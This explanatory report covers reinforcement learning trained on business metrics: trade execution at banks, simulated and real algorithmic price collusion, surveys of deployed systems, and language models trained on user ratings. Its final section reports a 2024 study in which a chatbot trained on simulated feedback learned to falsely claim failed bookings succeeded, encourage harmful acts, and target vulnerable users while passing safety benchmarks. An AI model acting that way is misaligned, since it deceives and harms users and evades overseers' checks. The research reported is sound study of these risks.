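A pension fund that wants to sell a large block of shares has much the same problem as a merchant with a daily ad budget. Each has a fixed amount to sell or spend by a deadline, and its own activity can worsen the prices it gets. The fund usually gives the order to a broker, whose software decides when to offer each part and at what price. This task, called trade execution, is narrow because the fund has already decided what to sell and how much.

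### Selling a block of shares

Stock exchanges such as NASDAQ keep an order book, which lists the prices and quantities at which traders are willing to buy or sell. A limit order states the worst price a trader will accept, and any unmatched part waits in the book. A market order trades immediately at the best available prices.

Suppose a broker has 5,000 shares to sell. The highest offer from a buyer is $19.99 and the lowest asking price is $20.01, so the midpoint is $20. Buyers have placed orders for 2,000 shares at $19.99, 2,000 at $19.98 and 1,000 at $19.96. A market order would sell the shares at an average of $19.98, which is 0.1 per cent below the midpoint, so the sale would cost 10 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). A limit order at $20.01 would do better if buyers came, but the price might fall while the broker waited.

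Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, trained a program to handle this trade-off. They did part of the work at Lehman Brothers, then a large investment bank. The state always included the time left and the number of shares left. Some versions also included market data, such as the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. For an order of 10,000 shares over two minutes, a simple version distinguished four levels of remaining shares and acted every 30 seconds.

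At each step, the program cancels its previous order and offers all its remaining shares at a new limit price. The reward is the money it receives, which the team measured against the bid-ask midpoint at the start. At the deadline, the program sells any leftover shares with a market order, at whatever price is available.

Because the deadline fixes the last action, the program can learn backwards. It first works out what the final market order would cost in each situation. It then moves back one step, tries every price on historical data, and adds the immediate cost to the cost of the situation that follows. For each situation x and price a, it keeps a running average:

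c(x, a) ← n/(n + 1) · c(x, a) + 1/(n + 1) · [immediate cost + lowest cost from the next situation]

Here n is the number of times the program has already tried that price in that situation. This is close to Q-learning with costs in place of rewards, except that the later values are already final when it needs them.

The program also learns a lot from its data because it can reuse any moment in the records with any number of shares and any amount of time left to trade. This assumes that its orders don't affect other traders. In training, the order book moved on as if the program had never traded. In testing, the simulator kept the program's effects on the book, but the other orders still came from historical records, so other traders couldn't react to the program's trades. Alibaba's auction simulator had a similar limitation.

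Nevmyvaka and colleagues used 18 months of records for Amazon, Qualcomm and NVIDIA shares, with 12 months for training and six for testing. Their main baseline offered the whole order at the best single limit price and sold whatever remained at the deadline. A program given only the time and shares left cut trading costs by 27 to 36 per cent relative to this baseline. Adding three facts about the market cut the remaining costs by another 13 per cent on average. The researchers put the total saving at 50 per cent or more, but the averages combine to roughly 37 to 44 per cent, so their figure probably describes the better cases.

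The learned policies make sense to a human trader. They accept lower prices when time is short and many shares remain, and the exact prices differ from stock to stock. The imbalance between the volumes of outstanding buy and sell orders helped predict trading costs, but adding it to the state saved only 0.13 per cent, because the better forecast did not change the best price to ask.

### What JPMorgan and RBC have disclosed

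Two banks have announced that they use reinforcement learning to execute clients' orders. JPMorgan began testing a system called LOXM in Europe in early 2017. Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), which relays a Financial Times report, says LOXM learned from billions of past and simulated trades. JPMorgan limited how LOXM could trade while it learned and kept it within the bank's existing risk controls. According to a report republished by Pulse, the bank claimed that in trials LOXM brought significant savings and far outperformed manual and automated methods.

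The most detailed public description of LOXM comes from a conference talk by Vacslav Glukhov, who led the bank's research on electronic trading in Europe. According to Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM and why we shouldn’t be using single stock algos* (2018), he said that LOXM chooses how much to place, at what price and for how long. It trained on simulated orders and their simulated effect on the market. He also said the bank was "moving very cautiously" because the prospects for deep learning in electronic trading were not yet clear.

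Later that year, *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) described what seems to be the same line of work, though it doesn't name LOXM. It says the bank was running the second generation of a reinforcement-learning system for placing limit orders. The team trained separate policies for small tasks, such as placing a patient order or an urgent one, and then trained longer-term policies to combine them. This helped the system handle long sequences of decisions, since software that reconsiders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go. It also made the system's behaviour easier to explain, which regulators in some regions require.

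The paper also discusses risk, which average rewards ignore. Suppose one way of trading is equally likely to save 10 basis points or lose 5, while another always saves 2. An ordinary learner prefers the gamble because it saves 2.5 on average. Bacoyannis and colleagues propose ranking choices by their certainty equivalent,

CE = U⁻¹(E[U(x)])

where U is a utility function that describes the client's attitude to risk and E is the average over possible outcomes. For a cautious client with U(x) = −e^(−x/10), the gamble is worth slightly less than nothing, so the software should take the sure saving.

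The most important distinction in JPMorgan's paper is between actions that lead to bad outcomes in training and actions that people forbid for other reasons. Software can learn to avoid the first kind, but people have to build in prohibitions on the second, because nothing in training penalizes those actions. JPMorgan's policy could choose only from a bounded set of actions.

RBC, a Canadian bank, launched its order execution system, Aiden, in October 2020 for American and Canadian shares. RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research centre, explains the design in a technical article, *Aiden – Reinforcement Learning for Order Execution*. The state is several hundred measurements of the market and of Aiden's own recent behaviour. The action is a level of urgency, ranging from trading immediately to withdrawing existing orders, and separate software turns that level into a specific order.

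Aiden's reward compares the prices it gets with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the period, weighted by size. If 1,000 shares change hands at $20.00 and 3,000 at $20.20, the VWAP is $20.15. This benchmark doesn't penalise a broker when the whole market falls, but it is still a proxy. If a broker's order makes up half of the trading, the broker's own prices account for half of the benchmark, so selling too fast lowers the benchmark too and looks less costly than it is. No public evidence suggests that Aiden has learned to exploit this.

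RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* says that Aiden learns from its experiences in the market and adjusts to changing conditions in real time. The technical article instead describes training in a simulated market, sometimes with several agents competing. Both accounts could be true even if Aiden's policy never updates from live trades, because a fixed policy still responds to new conditions. Neither account makes clear whether the policy does update from live trades.

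RBC claims that Aiden can "significantly reduce slippage", the gap between the expected price and the price a client gets. The press release in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020) mentions a standardised evaluation designed to remove bias, but gives no figure for the reduction.

Very little is published about how well either system works. These accounts contain no measured savings, order counts or description of the trials that an outsider could check. JPMorgan did not respond to FIA's interview request for *Exploring data with AI* (2018), which notes that few banks were willing to reveal details. They have commercial reasons for secrecy, because a rival that knows how a broker's software trades can trade against it. Both systems ran in production, but we don't know how live results fed back into training, so we can't confirm that they meet this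 report's conditions for a useful case.

Later research provides figures, but only from simulations. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) tested a learned policy on 4,900 orders worth $21 billion. Its average price was 2.13 basis points worse than the price when each order arrived, compared with 5.23 for a standard strategy that aims for the volume-weighted average price. The difference would save about $6.5 million. But the result depends heavily on the simulator's model of how trading moves prices, which explained just over 2 per cent of the variation in new data. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes another learned policy that beat an even trading schedule in about two-thirds of simulations, by an average of 20 basis points.

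### How simulated sellers learn to keep prices high

Coordinated pricing shows why Bacoyannis and colleagues' distinction matters. If two shops charge high prices and neither undercuts the other, both make more money and their customers pay more. Software that learns only from profit gets no signal that anything is wrong.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market to see whether they would learn to do this. Each sells a slightly different product that costs 1 to make. In every period both set a price at the same time, and seller 1's share of customers is

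q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. This has the same form as the softmax in YouTube's recommender. If each seller simply made the best reply to the other's price, both would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. If they acted as a single monopoly, both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337.

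Each program can choose from 15 prices. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and its table has 3,375 entries. At first it picks prices at random, then it increasingly picks the price with the highest value in its table. The discount factor is 0.95. The programs don't communicate, and they start with no information about demand or each other.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far average profit rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

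Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, each with 1,000 runs, average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

High prices don't prove collusion, because they can also result from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work in which pricing systems charged too much because they ignored competitors when estimating demand. Economists therefore look for a strategy that makes undercutting unprofitable. To test for such a strategy, the team let the programs finish learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and observed how both set prices afterward.

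The table below shows a typical case, in which both had settled on a price of 1.78. The prices are averages from the paper, and the profits are calculated from its demand formula.

| Period | Price of the seller that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.353 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 |

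The seller that cuts its price gains 0.031 in one period and loses 0.073 in the next. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, that seller loses about 3 per cent of its discounted profits. Forced cuts were unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After some small cuts, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This further drop makes sense as a punishment, but not as a simple drift back to the usual prices.

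A table of numbers can support such a strategy because Q-learning includes the profits lost to later punishment in the value of the price cut that provoked it. If the rival's table now gives low prices the highest values after a cut, the state that follows a cut is worth less, so the value of undercutting falls. The rival's algorithm updates its table in the same way, using its own profits.

Two further tests support this account. When the team lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later punishment mattered much less, Δ fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. About 0.12 of the remaining Δ could come from the limited choice of prices. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not respond to a cut, profits were only modestly above the competitive level. Adding competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it; Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

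The result surprised many people because the software is so simple. Its table has no entry for a competitor's intentions, an agreement or a customer's loss, yet the software, guided only by its own profit, still produces a strategy that competition authorities want to prevent. A company that monitored only those profits would see a successful product. Nothing is hidden from the company, so whether the result bears on scheming is a separate question.

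The main practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. In a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if they change prices every hour, or about 19 months if they do so every minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, but the programs also learned in a stable market, while real sellers face new competitors, changing costs and rivals who replace their software. Calvano and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and leave the time scale open.

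Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues also found collusion when demand varied at random. Their later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, relaxes the assumption that sellers can see each other's prices and reports that Q-learning programs still learn to collude. The programs start price wars when they observe low prices, so an ordinary fall in demand can set one off even if nobody has cheated.

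Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simulated traders using reinforcement learning can learn to collude. Like the low bids of learners in simulated ad auctions, this result shows what learning can produce in a model market. It is not evidence about LOXM or Aiden, which execute orders that clients have already decided to place.

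### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, so the software can track every local competitor's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the disclosed prices to study how margins changed, meaning the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays.

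They didn't know which stations used the software, so they had to infer it from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two members of the team, explain that they looked for sudden changes in four measures:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
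- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each measure, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software became available.

Comparing adopters with other stations would still be misleading, because a station might buy the software when its market is already changing. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. They then estimated the effect of the adoption that resulted from this encouragement. The method works only if the encouragement affects margins through the software alone. A brand that changed its general pricing policy at the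 same time would distort the result.

Adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on these estimates, but Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with local competitors. If margins had risen only because the software got better at predicting what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimated that increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station had adopted it.

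If a station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 15 per cent increase in margin adds 1.2 cents a litre to the price, or €0.60 to a 50-litre tank. A 40 per cent increase adds 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 a tank. An earlier working paper by Assad and her colleagues reported smaller increases, of 9 per cent at stations with competitors and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both adopted. The pattern across types of market stayed the same, so it deserves more confidence than any single figure.

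The stations' behaviour also resembled the simulations. After every station in a market adopted, each was more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own. Their responses to price increases did not change. This finding may partly result from the method, which used faster responses to competitors as one sign of adoption. But that would not explain why only responses to cuts changed.

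The study's biggest weakness is that the software companies publish few details, so nobody outside them knows how the programs work. Their marketing describes artificial intelligence that learns from past sales and seeks higher profits, and Clark and Ershov think many such programs use reinforcement learning. But an engineer could produce the same behaviour by writing a rule that immediately matches every price cut. The stations may have used a learned policy, a demand forecast combined with a fixed rule, or different products in different places. The study is good evidence that automated pricing weakened competition, but it can't show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

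Competing stations may also have used the same software supplier. Software that receives data from all of them could coordinate their prices directly, without any program having to learn collusion by trial and error. Clark and Ershov note similar claims in more than 20 lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, which makes pricing software for landlords. In their account of the German study, they write that there is no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any particular software company or fuel brand.

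Such cases are difficult under competition law because it usually targets explicit agreements, and programs that learn separately don't make any. Some economists suggest banning particular pricing rules instead, arguing that software contains its rules in its code. However, a Q-learning program's code contains the update formula, while its pricing rule is spread over thousands of learned numbers and differs from one run to the next.

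Regulators could still test what a program does. Clark and Ershov suggest running it through simulated scenarios to see whether it punishes a competitor's price cut, essentially as Calvano and colleagues did with their sellers. The test would work whether the pricing rule was learned or written by hand. In Germany, authorities would first have to find out which stations use which software, and Clark and Ershov recommend a census for this.

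## How many such systems there were, and what they had in common

Nobody has counted the companies that trained software on business metrics by reinforcement learning. The nearest substitutes are surveys of published work, which describe only a few systems that ran in production before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of those systems belonged to the same few companies.

### What the surveys count

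Li's 2019 survey covered research in fields from energy to medicine, but its introduction mentioned only three sets of products and services. Google sold tools that automated the design of neural networks, Amazon offered a physical testbed, and Facebook had released Horizon, the platform behind its notifications. Only Horizon was clearly used to improve a business metric. Three years later, in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Li cited production systems at Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DiDi. He still wrote that reinforcement learning "starts to appear in production systems", and he ended by asking why practitioners hadn't adopted it more widely.

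*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* applies a stricter test, which requires documents showing what the software controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards it had and how the company measured its effects. Its table of confirmed deployments lists eleven examples. Two date from after 2022, and two others, a program that lays out computer chips and OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, used reinforcement learning to make a product rather than run a service. The remaining seven are recommenders at YouTube and Taobao, notifications at Facebook, search advertising at Alibaba, matching at DiDi, video compression, and cooling in two buildings.

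There were more than seven such systems. The table has no row for MSN or Lyft, and the survey describes other cases in its text, such as software that set real prices for thousands of products on Tmall, another Alibaba shopping site, from July 2018. But nearly all the confirmed deployments came from a few very large technology companies and AI laboratories. The one operator outside the technology industry was a budget hotel chain, whose managers accepted the software only after its designers had reduced the decision to a single discount.

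The strict test also excludes some well-known results. The survey treats the 2006 share-trading study as a test on historical data, and gives Alibaba's 2018 bidding agent a similar status for lack of live results. It leaves out Google's data centers on the grounds that no public primary source establishes that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. This last exclusion may be too strict, since Luo and colleagues, whose trials the survey accepts, say that Google's algorithm was similar to theirs. However, Google published much less detail.

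In the survey, improvements over live controls range from a fraction of a per cent to a few per cent, while those in simulators and tests on old data range from tens of per cent to more than 100 per cent. A live test compares new software with a system that the company has already spent years improving, while a simulator may leave out rivals, delays and faulty sensors.

### Why so few reached production

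*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* lists nine obstacles, two of which concern data. A company usually has to train its first policy on fixed logs from an older system, and it has no spare copy of its customers or machines to practise on. Mistakes therefore affect real customers or machines, so engineers allow few experiments and the logs contain little variety. Some systems also act only once an hour or once in several months. A game-playing program, by contrast, can play thousands of copies of a game at once.

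Other obstacles concern things the software can't observe or nobody has specified. Sensors don't show the build-up inside a pipe, and a viewing log doesn't show what the viewer was thinking. Sensors, machinery and rewards may respond after unknown delays. Operators often want several things at once and may never have written down their safety limits. Old logs seldom reveal those limits, because violations are rare.

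The remaining obstacles are the need to respond in real time, operators' demand for explanations, and very large sets of possible actions. The number of actions matters less if they resemble each other. A learner can manage millions of related videos more easily than a few hundred unrelated actions, because it has to try each unrelated action separately.

A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows that long horizons make old logs even less useful. In the simulation, a shop offers discounts of up to 25 per cent, and customers get used to the average discount offered so far. Of six pricing policies, the best is to offer no discount. The researchers estimated each policy's value from 500 logged sequences and compared their ranking with the true one.

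When the log came from a period in which the shop chose every discount at random, a method based on Q-learning produced a ranking whose correlation with the truth was −0.04, no better than guessing. The log contained every discount but almost no customers who were used to full prices, and the best policy deals mostly with such customers. With a log that combined seven earlier pricing policies and included these customers, the correlation rose to 0.70. Random choices were enough for Yahoo's replay method because it treated each visit as separate.

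*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of systems that have little data or interact with people, still names two central challenges. Exploration data is scarce, and the setting can change so much that engineers have to redesign and redeploy the software.

### Notifications, balloons and video files

Facebook used to filter notifications with supervised models that predicted clicks and other responses. These couldn't tell whether a notification had caused someone to return or whether that person would have come anyway. The Horizon version, which Gauci and colleagues describe, estimates the long-term value of sending a notification and of dropping it, then computes

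score = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q(send) − Q(drop)))

and sends the notification if the score reaches a threshold. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

Suppose the values of sending and dropping a notification are 5.1 and 5.0 for a daily user, and 2.0 and 1.0 for an occasional user. Their scores are 0.52 and 0.73, so with a threshold of 0.6 only the occasional user gets the notification. The daily user may be more likely to click, but for them the value of sending is only 0.1 higher than the value of dropping.

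Facebook also ran a separate controller that continually adjusted the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old system's. The software could change who received notifications, but could do little to raise the total. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions, but give no figure. In an example of offline evaluation on Facebook data, they predict 1.5 to 1.8 times the reward of the old policy. They also report better results from notifications to people who manage Facebook pages, and lower data use for 360-degree video.

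Loon, a sister company of Google, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon could only rise, sink or stay at its height, so it steered by finding a layer of air moving in a useful direction. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) explains that sparse wind measurements and wrong forecasts made this difficult. According to *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL* (2020), a reader's notes on the paper, the reward was 1 whenever the balloon was within 50 kilometres of its station.

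The controller learned entirely from tens of millions of simulated flight hours (Candido, 2020, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Engineers put a safety layer around the network before it flew. In July 2019 it kept a balloon over Peru closer to its target than the old system kept a nearby balloon. In a later 39-day test over the Pacific, with nearly 3,000 flight hours, the new controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power, partly because it drifted within the target area while the old one rushed towards the centre and overshot. Loon then adopted it for normal operations, but the company closed in 2021.

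Keeping balloons in range mattered to Loon's business because it gave customers below steadier service. But the controller wasn't trained on its own flights, so the case can't show what happens when a system repeatedly learns from the effects of its own actions.

Video compression is further from a business metric. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained a version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm, to choose one of 256 compression levels for each frame. A video has a limited number of bits, so using too many on a still conversation leaves too few for the action scene that follows.

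The program's reward depends on how its latest attempt compares with its past attempts at the same video and size limit. If both its running average and its latest attempt are within the limit, it earns 1 for better picture quality and −1 for worse. Otherwise it earns 1 for reducing the excess size and −1 for increasing it. On 3,062 test clips, this method cut the data needed for a given quality by 6.28 per cent on average. The program learned by compressing training videos, and its reward did not depend on viewers' behaviour, although smaller files do save a video company money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* records that it later ran on some live traffic.

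### Thirteen systems compared

The table covers systems that companies had tested or used live by the end of 2022. Each system has its own row, except that the two banks' systems share one, and some rows combine several versions of a system.

| System | Reward | Horizon | Possible actions | Policy updates | Who or what could limit or override it | Reported gain | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
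| Yahoo front page | Clicks | One decision | About 20 articles | After each visit, by design | Business rules | 12.5% more clicks, estimated from logs | Unlogged overrides distorted estimates |
| MSN | Clicks within ten minutes | One decision | Order of a few dozen articles | Every five minutes | Editors | 5.3% to over 25% more clicks | Logging errors hid bad policies |
| Facebook notifications | Activity, minus a cost for sending | Beyond the next notification | Send or drop | Daily | Controller on the sending rate | "Significant", no figure | No gain at first |
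| YouTube | User activity, formula unpublished | 4–10 hours | Nominations from millions of videos | In batches, from logs up to a day old | Ranking model | 0.85% more view time | One looser setting cut view time by 0.52% |
| Google data centers | Energy use | Unspecified | Cooling settings in a narrow range | As data accumulated | Operators and local controls | About 30% less energy than the historical baseline | None published |
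| Two buildings | Energy use | 15 minutes | 12 cooling settings | Daily | Trane, Google and automatic fallback | 9% and 13% less energy | Early models ignored the settings |
| Alibaba display ads | Value of ads won | One day | A multiplier on bids | After each round of live data | Cap on expected losses | 3.2% to 3.75% more purchases | Simulator misranked policies |
| DiDi | Driver income | Rest of the day | Matches between drivers and riders | Days to weeks, later ten seconds | Drivers and riders, by cancelling | 0.5% to 2% in several measures | Losses in some smaller cities |
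| Lyft | Fares | Later fares, discounted | Matches between drivers and riders | Every few seconds | Riders, by cancelling | 13% fewer unfilled requests | Early version made poor matches |
| JPMorgan and RBC | Trading results | Up to the length of an order | Size, price or urgency of orders | Unclear | Risk controls at JPMorgan | Savings claimed, no figures | None published |
| Loon | Time near a station | Later time in range, discounted | Rise, sink or stay | With new software releases | Safety layer | More time in range, less power | None published |
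| Video compression | Quality within a size limit | One video | 256 levels per frame | Before use, on training videos | Size limit set by people | 6.28% less data on test clips | Some videos exceeded the limit |

Eight of the thirteen systems meet the three conditions for a useful case: MSN, Facebook, YouTube, Google's data centers, the two buildings, Alibaba, DiDi and Lyft. Yahoo's policies had little effect on their own training data, the banks don't disclose enough to tell, and the last two systems learned before they went live.

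People decided in advance what kinds of action each system could take. YouTube's system could choose from an enormous number of videos, but it couldn't send an email or change a price instead. Most systems had horizons of a day or less. Most policies changed in batches. Lyft and DiDi were exceptions, but their fast updates changed only the estimates of what each location was worth. Engineers wrote the surrounding rules, and several systems passed their output to older software, which made the final decision.

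The reported gains ranged from under 1 per cent to about 30. Of the nine rows with a figure, only YouTube, Alibaba and DiDi show gains below 5 per cent. At YouTube and Alibaba, the new method had to beat a system that already learned from data, whereas the larger gains at MSN and in cooling came from replacing editors' rankings or hand-written rules. The Yahoo figure comes from logs, and the video compression figure comes from test clips. Lyft's 13 per cent is a fall in failures, not a rise in completed rides.

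These similarities can hide differences in what the systems acted on. People can change their behavior because of how a system treats them, while a cooling tower or the wind carrying a balloon can't. Viewers can tire of a recommendation, and drivers can quit. A cooling policy that works in a two-week test may need adjustment when the weather changes, but a policy that works on people for two weeks may itself change how they respond later.

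Other learners can also change the result, so a trial with a few users can greatly overstate the gain when everyone has the software. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes software that adjusted a bidding rule once an hour in Alibaba's search advertising. With ten advertisers who bid on different keywords, it raised purchases per yuan spent by 35 per cent. With a thousand advertisers competing against each other, the same method gained only 6.3 per cent. Adding everyone's total purchases to each agent's reward raised the gain to 13 per cent.

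The limits also differed in kind. The cooling software never generated a forbidden setting, however much energy it would have saved. A large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty in the reward. If sending a notification subtracts 1 point, the learner will send it whenever the expected benefit exceeds 1 point, and it will send any number of notifications if the benefit is large enough. Facebook's separate controller on the sending rate was therefore a useful addition to the penalty.

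### Who wrote the record

Employees of the companies that ran these systems wrote most of the accounts, and they often had a product or method to promote. Their papers are indispensable because they had data that no outsider could get. But companies can choose which tests to publish, and they have little reason to write papers about failed projects. Surveys can't correct for this because they draw on the same papers, and they can add mistakes. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that YouTube logs the probability of each recommendation, but Chen and colleagues had to estimate those probabilities because nobody had recorded them.

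Selective publication can make gains look larger than they are, even when every company measures honestly. Suppose many companies test changes that each raise a metric by 0.2 per cent, and chance typically moves a test result by 0.2 percentage points in either direction. If they publish only gains that pass the usual test of statistical significance, about one result in six is published, and the published gains average 0.5 per cent, two and a half times the true gain.

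Percentage changes are also hard to interpret without starting levels. Lyft's 13 per cent fall in unfilled requests would mean 0.65 fewer unfilled requests per hundred if 5 per cent had gone unfilled before, but only 0.13 fewer if 1 per cent had. Companies often treat these levels as commercial secrets, so outsiders can't convert a relative gain into rides, hours or money.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023), a later paper from Meta, shows that companies can report more. It gives a gain of 0.17 per cent in the main performance metric, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.30. The team repeated the comparison after launch and found a gain of 0.16 per cent. Even with about 50 billion ad impressions in each test, the interval was wide compared with the gain, which is a reason to be cautious about small improvements reported without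 an interval. The team also disclosed that the experiments needed for training had reduced performance by about half a per cent for two weeks, on a fraction of traffic.

The failures that companies publish are mostly ones that hurt their own results. The table's last column contains bad logs, weak simulators and models that ignored their inputs, all of which engineers had a reason to fix. Outsiders did much of the work on harm to other people. University economists estimated the rise in fuel margins, and independent researchers asked Twitter users whether they wanted the political posts that the ranking algorithm selected. Google's study of ads blindness is an important exception, but the harm to users also threatened the company's revenue.

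### What a missing report of harm can mean

None of the thirteen accounts describes a disaster. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to hear about one. Suppose we think there is a 30 per cent chance that a system caused some particular harm. Hearing no report of it would lower that chance to about 4 per cent if nine in ten such harms became public, but only to about 28 per cent if one in ten did.

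The first figure is closer to the truth for sudden, visible failures. If cooling software had shut down a large data center, customers would have noticed, and if DiDi's matching had left a whole city without cars for a day, newspapers would probably have reported it. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that these systems did not often cause large, abrupt failures, but it doesn't show how much of that was due to the learned policies and how much to the limits placed on them. A near miss that an operator or a backup system caught might never become public.

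For slow or scattered harms, the second figure is closer. A viewer can't know what their tastes would be with a different recommender, and the company may not know either if it never measured the effect. For example, we can learn almost nothing from DiDi's income totals about whether the lowest earners lost money.

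## Language models trained on user approval and sales

Companies now train language models on some of the same metrics as earlier systems, including ratings and clicks. MSN's ranker could move an article up the page, and Alibaba's bidding software set how much to pay for an ad, but neither could change the text. A language model can write new text, adapt it to what a user has just revealed, and make false claims.

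### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on where this freedom could lead. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The team then trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and used the new version in the next round. The older recommenders were trained in the same cycle, but on clicks instead of conversations.

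| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a wish to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | To encourage the wish, and even to advise on carrying it out |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going |
| Advice on a risky act, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after the user did it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
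| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model gave some bad advice about risky acts and often agreed with people about politics, but otherwise behaved well. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. Models from Google's larger Gemma 2 family learned it too.

In the booking setting, the model called a booking tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, something no recommender could have done.

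The model also didn't need a long horizon to learn to flatter and lie, because both earned good ratings within one or two exchanges. The simulated recommender that polarised its users, by contrast, had to change them over several recommendations before it gained anything. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the model did not become much more harmful.

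In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging drug use in every conversation would have put off the other 98 per cent, so the model could gain only by telling users apart. It still learned to target the vulnerable users when the team removed hints from their descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but left other differences in place. YouTube's system also distinguished between viewers, using their viewing history, but it couldn't write each of them a different argument.

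Behaviour this selective is hard to spot. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

The team's remedies were unreliable. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

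Scores on public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often did not change after the training. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. The safety examples improved the scores of models that were still harmful, so a company that relied on these tests could have confidently launched a harmful model.

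When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

The main objection is that the team decided in advance what the simulated users would reward, much as earlier researchers built changeable tastes into their simulated audiences. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up for risky acts was unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of real users would have to behave this way. That is plausible, but the experiment can't measure how many do. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who studied real people on lower-stakes tasks and found that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead its raters.

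Later work also suggests that one remedy may not suit every case. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) states in its full title that safety training can increase or reduce harmful misalignment, depending on how the environment is designed.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

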